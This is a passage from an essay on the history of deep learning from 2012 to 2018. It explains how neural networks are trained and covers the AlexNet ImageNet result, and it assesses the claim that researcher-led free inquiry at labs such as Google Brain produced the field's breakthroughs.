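# Deep learning from 2012 to 2018: researcher-led science and the turn to goal-directed AI projects

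## How deep learning moved from the margin to the centre of AI

Deep learning is a form of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting to examples. It uses neural networks with many layers, which learn their internal features from training data instead of relying on rules written by a programmer. Researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s, but the method remained a minority interest within AI until about 2012. By 2018 it was the main approach in computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and game playing, and today's language models build on designs from those years.

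People who worked in the field at the time often remember small groups picking their own problems, and contrast this with the large, planned and costly projects that came later. Judging that memory requires some knowledge of deep learning and of why so few people expected it to work.

### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs y₁, y₂ and so on of the units below it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the products to a constant of its own, the bias:

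x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The unit then passes its total input, x, through a fixed function and sends the result to the layer above. For decades the usual choice was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The bottom layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the top layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call a network deep if it has more than one hidden layer.

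To choose among a fixed set of labels, a network has one unit per label in its top layer, and the softmax formula turns the units' totals into probabilities that sum to one: pⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ). Training starts from small random weights and a large set of examples with known answers. For each example the program computes a cost, C = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The cost is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9.

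The program must then work out how each weight affects the cost. Backpropagation does this by applying the chain rule of calculus from the top layer downwards to calculate ∂C/∂w, the rate at which the cost changes when only that weight changes. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, w ← w − ε · ∂C/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. It usually averages the derivatives over a small random batch of examples before each step, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, several people had found the idea before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986, but their paper popularised the method and set off a new wave of enthusiasm.

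### Why most researchers expected little from deep networks

That enthusiasm for neural networks did not last, and the approach already had a bad reputation to overcome. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI scientists, published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of the simple networks of the time. According to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM, the whole approach was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, argue that Minsky and Papert's proofs about shallow networks convinced two generations of researchers to avoid neural networks of any kind.

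Cost was a stronger objection. Leech and colleagues estimate that the price of the relevant calculations fell by a factor of trillions between the 1960s and the time neural networks became dominant. They also cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that ordinary processors, which could not do the calculations in parallel, ran out of memory bandwidth before they could train a network with many layers.

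Researchers also had technical reasons to think that depth itself was the problem. In a network of many layers, the derivatives that backpropagation computes can differ enormously in size from one layer to the next, so that some layers barely learn. Many people also feared that training would get stuck at a poor set of weights that no small change could improve. Another worry was overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable weights fits the accidents of its training examples and fails on new ones. Statistical theory seemed to imply that large networks could not avoid this. Leech and colleagues say this misapplied the theory and kept the field working with models that had too few weights. Hinton and colleagues explain that, of the known remedies, penalising large weights or stopping training early removed much of a network's power, while very large training sets required a lot of computation.

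Rival methods, meanwhile, did better. Standard speech recognition systems modelled sounds with mixtures of bell curves, and decades of tuning had made them very hard to beat. In computer vision, specialists designed by hand the features that a program should extract from an image, and many thought they could learn nothing from a method that skipped this step. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

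Some of these doubts were reasonable. The three Toronto researchers concede in the same prologue that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. The sceptics mistook this shortage for a defect in the method.

### Speech recognition turned first

Evidence against the sceptics began to build up in speech recognition. Speech recognisers of that time had an acoustic model, which converted sound into probabilities over fragments of spoken sounds, and a second component that combined the fragments into words. In 2009 two graduate students replaced the acoustic model with a deep network, using graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that perform many calculations in parallel. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) reports that the network slightly outperformed the best existing system on TIMIT, a small benchmark,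 and that this revived the interest of several leading speech groups.

Larger tests followed at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and Hinton and colleagues collected the results. On Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations, a deep network with seven hidden layers cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. A conventional system needed about 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to reach 18.6%. On Google's voice input service, a deep network made 23% fewer errors than the best conventional system. The gain was smaller on IBM's broadcast news task, where the error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%.

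Training for these early speech networks usually started with a slow extra step, in which each layer in turn learned to model unlabelled sound. Many people thought deep networks needed this step, but on Switchboard it made a difference of less than one percentage point, which removed one more supposed obstacle. Speech research had its own practices, however, so researchers who worked on images could still doubt that deep networks would succeed in their field.

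### The ImageNet result of 2012

A contest in labelling photographs helped move deep learning to the centre of AI. In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began assembling ImageNet, a collection of images from the web, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to label them. It grew to over 15 million images in some 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for the test. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none was right. The organisers withheld the test labels so that entrants could not tune their programs to them.

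*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, credits the idea of entering the ImageNet competition to Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students at the University of Toronto. Sutskever believed that neural networks would perform better with more data, and ImageNet offered far more than any earlier collection. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, who had already written fast GPU code for networks of this kind, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton, their supervisor and the project's principal investigator, later told the museum that the idea was Sutskever's and that Krizhevsky had made it work.

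The network, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers with weights. The first five were convolutional, so each unit took input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights were used at every position in the image. An edge detector learned in one corner therefore works anywhere in the image, and the network needs far fewer weights. LeCun and others had developed this design over many years. Krizhevsky and colleagues considered the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most important of their version's novel or unusual features. It replaces the logistic function with max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. In a small comparison, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with a traditional function. Without that speed, they wrote, they could not have experimented with networks of this size.

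The use of two GPUs was second on their list. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580 card, so they split its units evenly between two cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images. The hardware was modest for the time. That same summer, Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford had trained a network on a cluster of 16,000 computers, according to Markoff (2012) in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*.

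Overfitting was a real danger, as sceptics had warned, because the network had 60 million weights and a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies only about ten bits of information per image. The team used two main methods to reduce it. They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, then only a few months old, which switches off each hidden unit with probability one half every time the network processes a training example. This prevents units from relying on particular other units, so each has to learn something useful on its own. Leaving out either measure led to substantial overfitting.

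The table combines the official results in ImageNet's archive with the single-network figure from the paper.

| Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | One network | 18.2% |
| Toronto | Average of five networks, contest data only | 16.4% |
| Toronto | Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on a larger ImageNet release | 15.3% |
| University of Tokyo | Several hand-designed image features, combined | 26.2% |
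| Oxford | Hand-designed shape and colour features | 27.0% |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe and INRIA | Hand-designed shape and colour features | 27.1% |

Without extra training images, the Toronto entry had an error rate of 16.4%, almost ten points below the runner-up's 26.2%. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one, which uses the 15.3% that Toronto achieved with extra images. The three best rival teams finished within one point of each other, which suggests that the hand-designed approach was close to its limit. According to ImageNet's own analysis, the Toronto entry beat the runner-up in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

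Krizhevsky presented the result at a vision conference in Florence in October 2012. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) includes an interview with a vision researcher who described the field's leading figures searching for objections. Someone asked whether the network could cope if the object in the image moved, and LeCun answered from the back of the room. Li asked LeCun whether these models really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. The account conveys the mood well but is weak on detail, and its error rates do not match the official ones. It also claims that Hinton locked Krizhevsky in a room until the network worked. Hsu's version, in which the students took the initiative, is safer to rely on because Krizhevsky supplied clarifications for it and Hinton reviewed the text.

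A neural network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had already won four image contests in 2011, and a program from the same group had beaten the average human at recognising German traffic signs. Vision researchers were largely unmoved because the datasets were small. The 2012 result was harder to dismiss because it came on a large benchmark of ordinary photographs that the vision community had built, and the margin was too wide for any adjustment of the older methods to close. The Toronto team also released their GPU code, so anyone could check the result. The remaining suspicion, that the network was good at only one contest, faded when Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley adapted it to locate objects within a picture and again overtook the existing methods. Within a year or two most of the field had switched. According to Hsu, the share of leading vision papers that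 used neural networks went from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

### From vision to language, 2012 to 2018

Other fields followed over the next six years. The main steps were these:

- **2012, speech:** Google brings a deep network into voice search on Android phones.
- **2012, vision:** The Toronto network wins the ImageNet contest.
- **2013, games:** DeepMind, a London start-up, trains a network to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.
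- **2014, translation:** Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduce attention, which lets a translation network weigh the words of the source sentence afresh for each word it produces.
- **2015, vision:** Much deeper networks bring the ImageNet error close to the human level, about a third of what it was in 2012.
- **2015–2016, games:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a professional Go player and then Lee Sedol, one of the strongest in the world.
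- **2016, translation:** Google moves its translation service to neural networks.
- **2017, translation:** Google researchers publish the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
- **2018, language models:** OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT first learn to predict missing or upcoming words in large amounts of text, a stage called pre-training, and then adapt to particular tasks.

Leech and colleagues list speech after vision, games and translation in the order in which deep learning came to dominate these fields, which seems to contradict the speech results from 2009 onwards. They probably place it later because the early speech systems replaced only one component of a recogniser with a neural network, whereas later systems used a network for the whole task.

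### Bottom-up research and basic research

Participants often call the work of these years "bottom-up basic research", a phrase that combines two separate properties. Research is bottom-up if the people doing it choose the problem and the method. It is basic if its purpose is to learn something, with no particular application required in advance. Some projects had both properties, some had only one or the other, and some had neither.

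AlexNet was bottom-up work driven by curiosity. Two students wanted to know whether a large network would do well on a large dataset, and nobody had asked them for a product. Other students of Hinton's did bottom-up work with an application in view. Markoff reported that in October 2012 they won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to predict from chemical structure which molecules were likely to make effective drugs. Merck had set the task, but nobody had assigned it to the students, who decided to enter at the last minute and knew nothing specific about how the molecules bind to their targets.

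Google's voice search had neither feature. The company wanted a working service on its phones, and its engineers built one. But they used essentially the same technique that the two graduate students had tried on TIMIT three years earlier, so an idea could move from one category to another quite quickly.

The remaining combination, basic research on a problem the organisation picks, is the least familiar, and it became important later. David Luan, who joined the AI company OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and led its engineering, described it in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. When he arrived, OpenAI already had a large project on playing the video game Dota, which served no product. Luan's task, as he tells it, was to move OpenAI away from being a smaller copy of Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, where researchers chose the subjects of their papers.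 OpenAI would leave some room for that, but would mainly ask "what are the big scientific outcomes that you want to show?" and then do whatever it took to achieve them, whether or not the methods were novel.

Whether research needs an application and who should choose the problems are separate questions. Evidence that research without a required application paid off does not show that researchers should choose the problems, because OpenAI's projects also had no required application. Likewise, a success that began with a researcher's own choice of problem is little evidence of whether companies should fund work with no use in sight.

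### When the period ended

There is no agreed end date for this period. Luan dates the era of "you and your three best friends" writing a paper that changes the world to 2012 to 2017, and says the game changed in 2017 without most labs noticing. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the age of research ran from about 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025. Based on the amount of computation used in training, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) date the start of a large-scale era to late 2015 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

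Luan and Sutskever disagree largely because they are dating different events. Luan dates the change to when one lab reorganised itself, and Sutskever to when GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with size, convinced nearly everyone else. Both men also had a stake in the story, since each was running a company whose strategy depended on his interpretation. A cut-off of 2018 falls between their dates and is best treated as the middle of a gradual change.

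Some researchers already believed in 2012 that deep learning would improve with scale. That year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their results would improve if one simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and Hinton told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully". Organisations later changed how they acted on that belief.

Explanations of the period's success and its end differ. One is that the breakthroughs came because a handful of labs hired able people and let them follow their own ideas. Another credits shared benchmarks, large datasets and faster chips, which steered many groups towards much the same results. A third is that small groups had gone about as far as they could, and further progress needed concentrated projects. Critics of the large technology companies argue instead that those firms closed an open field by gathering up the staff, data and computing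 power.

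## The view that free inquiry produced the breakthroughs, and the labs that allowed it

People who worked in the labs of the 2010s often credit the period's success to the freedom they had. In their account, companies hired strong researchers and let them choose their problems and publish what they found, and useful inventions followed. Brian Lee, a former Google Brain researcher, makes this case at length in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay on his blog, Modern Descartes. He drafted it in December 2022, a month before Google laid him off, and published it in April 2023, the week after the company merged Brain with DeepMind.

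Lee writes that academics who knew machine learning had long had to choose between freedom at a university and much better pay at a company, where they would usually have to work on advertising, recommendations or search ranking. Google Brain, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook AI Research offered both. By Lee's account, Google paid hundreds of people to do pure research, at about ten times what a university would offer. His own team applied machine learning to smell, and he asks why Google would want that research.

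Part of his answer is a list of what Brain gave the company: TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks; the TPU, Google's own chip for running them; a much better Google Translate; JAX, a newer library for the same kind of calculation; and the Transformer. He includes only projects that began as pure research and now have a significant effect on profit. He says the list would be far longer if he relaxed either condition, citing machine learning for medical images as an example. He says the cause was "arguably" Brain's "freewheeling, bottom-up, researcher-centric culture", and he thinks managers with business training would have destroyed the source of these successes.

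Lee also argues that managers tolerated this because, in the early years of deep learning, nobody knew what the method could do, so nobody outside the research group knew enough to overrule it. Once executives felt they understood the technology, they began to direct the research. If he is right, the researchers' freedom depended on executives' ignorance and was bound to shrink as the research succeeded.

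The list is good evidence that open-ended work can succeed, but weaker evidence that freedom was the cause, because Lee counts only the successes. He does not say how many free projects failed, or how planned projects of the same size turned out. Some entries may not belong on the list. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an interviewer reminds Jeff Dean, who co-founded Brain, of the worry behind the first TPU, which was that Google would have to double its stock of processors if all its users spoke to its voice service for about three minutes a day. The TPU therefore began with a product need, and hardly as pure research.

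### Public money kept the researchers together

Many of the people these companies hired had spent years in a field that few others would fund. Several stayed in contact through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by public money. Hinton became a fellow of its first programme, on AI, robotics and society, in 1987, soon after he moved to Canada from the United States. According to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme in 2004, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its stated aim was to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build computers that learn in similar ways.

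The group had pitched its programme in a Vancouver hotel to Mel Silverman, a physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to support. About 15 people attended, from computer scientists to biologists. Silverman noticed that the others went quiet when Hinton spoke, and he convinced CIFAR to give them about $10 million over ten years. Shared among that many people, $1 million a year was too little to equip many laboratories, so the regular contact probably mattered more than the grants. Hinton told the University of Toronto that the unofficial gatherings he held with LeCun and Bengio before a yearly conference in Vancouver were "very important meetings", where a fairly small group discussed unpublished ideas.

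The programme also trained newcomers. In 2005 it held a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 competitively chosen participants, and its successors have since taught more than 2,700 people. Early members of the programme included Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google Brain; LeCun, who went to Facebook; and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who later directed AI research at Apple.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides for the University of Toronto's governing council, Hinton gives public funding the main credit. He lists thirty years of government-funded basic research in Canada, from 1987 to 2017, and beneath it the breakthroughs in speech in 2009, images in 2012 and translation in 2014. He had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was presenting a new institute that depended on public money. But the dates support him on one point. His university group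 produced the speech and image results before any company had bought it, so industrial labs do not deserve the credit for them.

Patient funding and freedom were not enough on their own. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, one of the first neural networks, with US Navy funding at a Cornell laboratory that the university barely supervised. As the journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021), Rosenblatt cared more about how the brain works than about building useful devices. By the early 1970s the idea had been largely abandoned, partly because his machine could do little beyond reading printed letters. Dean had a similar experience on a smaller scale. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990 he trained neural networks on a machine with 32 processors, and he told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that the networks needed about a million times more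 computing power to solve real problems.

### How the companies bought in

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project of Dean, Ng and Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, inside Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative ideas. It had four or five people at first. Ng wanted to make neural networks a hundred or a thousand times larger, and many of his friends told him it was a terrible idea. Quoc Le, his doctoral student at Stanford, joined as the first intern because his experiments had persuaded him that only more data and more computation made much difference. Dean, who joined in late 2011, had the same instinct, and revived two methods from his thesis for spreading training over many machines. One gives each machine a copy of the network and different examples to work on, and the other splits the network itself across the machines.

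The team's first well-known result was the large 2012 network that Markoff reported on. It ran on about 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, which his report called "computers". The network was trained for about a week on unlabeled still images from YouTube, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats. Nobody had ordered the experiment, so it was fully bottom-up research, but the researchers already believed in scale and had gone to Google because it had the machines. Their freedom mattered here because it let them use a great deal of hardware to pursue a strong hunch.

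Recruitment at this stage could be informal. Noam Shazeer, who later co-invented the Transformer, had left Google some years before. In 2012 he visited for lunch with his wife, and they happened to sit next to Dean and the early Brain team. Dean told him they were making good progress with deep neural networks, and Shazeer rejoined the company.

The ImageNet result then led companies to bid for the researchers behind it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work. On a Toronto lawyer's advice, he formed a company with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, later known as DNNresearch, and invited competing bids. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) places the sale at Harrah's, a Lake Tahoe hotel, in December 2012. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up, bid by email. Google won and completed the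 purchase in March 2013. The price was $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025).

That comes to nearly $15 million for each of the company's three people. Google was buying their judgment about what to work on next, which would make little sense if it planned to hand them a list of tasks. It also knew Hinton quite well, since he had already worked there under Dean as what Jacobs (2025), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, calls a "64-year-old intern".

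Other companies soon followed. In December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to direct a new laboratory, Facebook AI Research, and he kept a part-time professorship at New York University. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports, and ran it separately from Brain for nine years. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and encouraged its researchers to publish. Sutskever left Google to help found it.

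The free industrial labs came after the 2012 breakthrough, as companies competed for a few dozen people who understood the method. Companies offered research freedom partly to recruit them. Researchers with several offers could insist on choosing their own problems, and an employer that refused would lose them to a rival. The evidence that free inquiry produced the breakthroughs therefore has to come mainly from what these labs did after 2013, such as the Transformer, and from the earlier university work.

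### The terms that attracted researchers

Joint posts let companies hire professors without requiring them to leave their universities. LeCun kept his post at New York University, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. Ng was on the Stanford faculty when he started Google Brain. Professors kept their students and academic standing, and companies got an early look at the best of those students. Whether universities lost more than they gained is disputed.

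Internships had a similar effect. Le came to Google Brain as an intern in 2011 and stayed. He was lead author on the paper about the YouTube network and later a central figure in neural machine translation. Ng remembers Hinton as the third intern he recruited, a sign of how few people there were to choose from.

Pay rose quickly. Hinton's slides cite a New York Times report that companies paid new deep learning PhDs between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. If Lee is right about the tenfold gap, researchers who chose a university instead gave up a lot of money for independence, and the industrial labs removed most of the reason to do so.

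Few people had such doctorates, so Google began to train its own researchers. In October 2015 it launched the Google Brain Residency, a twelve-month paid position for people who wanted to learn deep learning research, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) describes a group that ranged from new graduates with bachelor's degrees to people with doctorates, in subjects that included physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. Some had years of industry experience. Raffel writes in *My Year at Brain* that the best description he had heard of the residency was a year of a PhD, but at Brain instead of a university. For beginners it resembled the first year, without the classes.

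Residents seem to have had real choice over what they researched. Ryan Dahl, a software developer in the first class, wrote on his site tinyclouds that he wanted to clean up old films and television programmes, turning grainy black-and-white footage into high-resolution colour. Melody Guan, who came from statistics, physics and chemistry, enjoyed "the autonomy that I was given to research diverse topics of my choosing". Her words appear in *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), an official progress report by two former residents.

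Within seven months, the programme's first class had submitted 21 papers to conferences, on subjects as varied as music, protein structure and the theory of which networks can be trained. After a year it had published more than 30, and another 18 were under review. Many residents stayed at Google as full-time researchers, and others went on to doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford.

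The intake grew from 27 in 2016 to 35 in 2017. By 2019 the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley's *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (2019). Its name and scope had also changed. Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018) explains that residents now joined a wider set of Google teams, which worked on machine learning "and its applications". Facebook, later renamed Meta, offered a similar year, but Meta's *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program* promises a research problem "of mutual interest", which is less freedom than letting residents choose their own.

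The residency is probably the closest thing to a test of the free-inquiry view, since it gave people with little standing in the field a year, a mentor and Google's computers. They did well, which suggests that there was plenty of talent outside the field and that lack of access had held it back. The test is flawed, though, because Google picked the residents and no comparison group worked on assigned problems. The residents also didn't work alone. Every paper that Dean and Phillips list has at least one co-author from outside the residency, often an established figure such as Le, Hinton or Samy Bengio. Residents could choose any mentor, but they still had to work on something that a mentor wanted to do.

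Lee taught himself enough machine learning in about two years to "blend in" at Brain, and he thinks most early researchers in the field had likewise come from other subjects and taught themselves. Lee thinks this made it easy to carry deep learning into chemistry or medicine, whereas by 2023 most new recruits had doctorates in machine learning and had seen problems only from that side. In his experience, chemists learn machine learning more easily than machine learning specialists learn chemistry, although he admits he has met only the chemists who succeeded.

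Freedom to publish attracted researchers because their reputations depended on published papers. Lee writes in Modern Descartes that Brain often had more papers at the leading conferences than entire universities. He adds that secrecy would have protected less than it seems to, because researchers can quit and take their knowledge with them.

For some time Google also tied the promotion of researchers to recognition from outside the company. Lee finds this amusing, since if the senior researchers on Google's promotion committees could not judge which research was significant, business managers had no chance of doing so. The rule protected researchers whose work was of no use to any product, but it also gave all researchers a reason to choose problems that reviewers at the main conferences would admire.

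### Why a company would pay for this

Lee considers several reasons for a company to fund research of this kind, and concludes that most of them had weakened by 2023.

Academics usually assume that companies ran these laboratories for prestige. A well-known laboratory helps a company hire, and Google needed thousands of machine learning engineers as well as a few stars. Lee says he did not consider applying to Apple because it had so little presence in the field. He believes that his own team, which worked on smell, was partly a prestige project. But a university earns money from prestige, because it takes a cut of every research grant, while a company has to pay to attract stars and then to keep them. Uber's AI laboratory seemed to Lee to exist only for prestige, and it closed after a new chief executive arrived.

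The hope of inventions is more respectable, and Lee's list shows that it was reasonable. Google had difficulty turning its inventions into products. Dean told Patel that Google had a chatbot called Meena before ChatGPT came out, and that many employees chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic. The company judged it as a search engine, which should always be right, and Meena was often wrong. Dean says they did not fully appreciate how useful such a system could be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a letter to the vet. Lee describes the same failure from the researchers' side. He thinks many of them left because they believed Google was sitting on their work, and he regards the company's $400 million investment in Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as a hedge against its own labs.

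None of this makes the research a bad investment overall. Much of Brain's work paid for itself directly, as Lee says at the start of his essay. A better training method, for instance, cuts the computing bill for every model the company trains. It is less certain that the open-ended research paid off for Google, because society clearly gained but Google's share of the gain is hard to measure.

Google also hoped that research would keep it ahead of competitors, and it had a precedent. In the 2000s it published descriptions of its systems for handling data on thousands of machines, and other organisations took five to ten years to produce usable copies. When it released TensorFlow in 2015, the pattern seemed to be repeating. Within a few years, however, Facebook's rival library PyTorch and Nvidia's GPUs had overtaken TensorFlow and Google's TPU. Lee attributes this to machine learning being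 too young to have barriers to entry. He estimates that the number of researchers grew about 25% a year for a decade, or roughly ninefold. At that rate, no employer could stay ahead simply by hiring.

A company can benefit from giving research away if doing so enlarges a field it profits from, an idea Lee calls the catalyst theory. Google wanted better language technology, so it published its method for turning one sequence of words into another in 2014 and the Transformer in 2017, and researchers everywhere improved on both. Publishing is worthwhile as long as the company gains more from the field's growth than it spends on the research. The calculation changes when a rival can also capture much of that gain. Few companies had both the customers and the computing power to offer such technology to a billion people, but after OpenAI allied itself with Microsoft, Google had a competitor that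 did. Lee thought the theory "almost certainly dead" at Google by 2023.

Google's leaders are less gloomy about it. Jacobs reports that when Hinton asked Dean on stage in 2025 whether the company regretted publishing the Transformer paper, Dean answered "No." Shazeer's reason, in his interview with Patel, is that AI is far from a fixed pie, so everybody can gain. Both men worked for Google when they spoke and could hardly have called its most famous paper a mistake, so the company's current practice is better evidence. Shazeer says it publishes "a little less", and Dean says it may hold back what it considers "super critical" or release a technique in a product before describing it. Yet Google still had more than 175 papers accepted at a single conference in 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), so counting papers would not show what the company now leaves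 out.

Companies also allow free inquiry so that they have experts on call. Lee compares this to a retainer fee, because researchers follow their own interests in good times and the company drafts them when something unexpected happens. He doubts that it works, because people whose projects have just been cancelled may leave. Shazeer, for example, co-invented the Transformer at Google but had left by the time ChatGPT caught the company unprepared, and he rejoined only in 2024.

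Lee is most critical of the belief that machine learning would let Google enter other industries. Brain worked on medical images, weather, DNA and protein data, and the science was often good. But a hospital or a drug company can learn machine learning more easily than Google can learn medicine, and he cites Google Health as the most prominent disappointment. The benefits tended to go to firms already in those industries.

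Most of these motives depended on cheap money, the lack of a close competitor, and a technology that executives did not yet understand. For several years Google had all three conditions, so it could afford to let researchers choose their own directions and did not have to decide which of its motives was the real one. When the conditions changed, so did the case for funding this kind of research, even though researchers were still producing inventions.

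### How free the researchers were

Some of the work was much closer to products than the memoirs suggest. Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*, credits the Brain team with more than 1,000 deep learning projects, which had improved services such as YouTube, translation and photo search. In the same article, Dean says that Google's Maps team wanted to read business names in street photographs, so researchers trained a network to find which pixels contained text. Another part of the Maps team then used the same kind of network to find rooftops in satellite images and estimate where solar panels were. Later the researchers tried this kind of network on medical scans.

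In that example a product team chose the problem and the researchers chose the method, so the work was only partly bottom-up. Starting from a product team's request did no obvious harm to the research, since the solution proved useful beyond what the team had asked for. A researcher at Brain could work on smell or on reading shop signs. This mixture was probably important to the arrangement, because the useful projects gave executives a reason to leave the others alone.

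DeepMind fits Lee's account less well. He contrasts Brain's bottom-up culture with DeepMind's top-down one, and expected the two to clash after the merger. Yet he also names AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, among the great successes of the time. If a more directed lab could produce these, breakthroughs did not require the freedom to choose the problem. That freedom may still have helped researchers find things nobody was looking for, but this is a narrower claim.

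DeepMind also did practical work, though its leaders set its direction. Dean told Vanian that it had worked with the staff who run Google's data centres to control the cooling through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. The system had about 18 controls to set and a clear measure of success, which was lower power use within safe temperatures. It found settings that worked, although the operators had thought them odd.

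Researchers at all these companies depended on their employers' computers. In 2012 Krizhevsky could train a prize-winning network on two graphics cards in his bedroom without anyone's approval, but a few years later a competitive experiment might require a share of a corporate cluster. Google Brain gave researchers equal credits for its chips, which they could pool. This protected small projects but made very large ones difficult. Researchers could also need permission to use data. When Le and a colleague wanted to train an early chatbot, they had to persuade Google's internal technical support department to let them use its records. Employers granted this freedom and could take it away, as Google did in 2023 when it ended Lee's employment.

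This testimony needs to be read with care. Lee wrote about a culture he valued and was about to lose. The residency posts were partly advertisements, and the one by Dean and Phillips ends with a call for applications. Dean and Shazeer were leading Gemini, Google's main AI model, when they looked back on Brain. Sandusky's account of CIFAR appeared on CIFAR's own website on the day of Hinton's Nobel Prize. All of these people had done well out of the system they describe, and researchers who used their freedom to spend three years on an idea that failed have written far less about it.

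Records show, independently of anyone's memory, that Google paid $44 million for a company of three people and that Google's residents published papers on music and proteins under the company's name. These records confirm that the labs tolerated work far from their business. But a list of authors does not show who first suggested the subject, or what happened to the suggestions that nobody took up.

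## The view that benchmarks, data and faster chips steered the field

Researchers in the labs of the 2010s could often choose their own problems, yet many made similar choices. A rival explanation of the period attributes this to shared tests, which set the standard for progress, and to cheap parallel chips, which determined which methods could do well on those tests. If so, ImageNet and the video game industry, which created the market for those chips, mattered more than the freedom Google's managers allowed.

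### How a benchmark directs a field without a manager

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines a benchmark as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to say which digit an image shows, and the score is the share of correct answers.

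The score is an average over the test examples. If there are n of them, and ℓ measures how wrong the model f is on an example with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, the test error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

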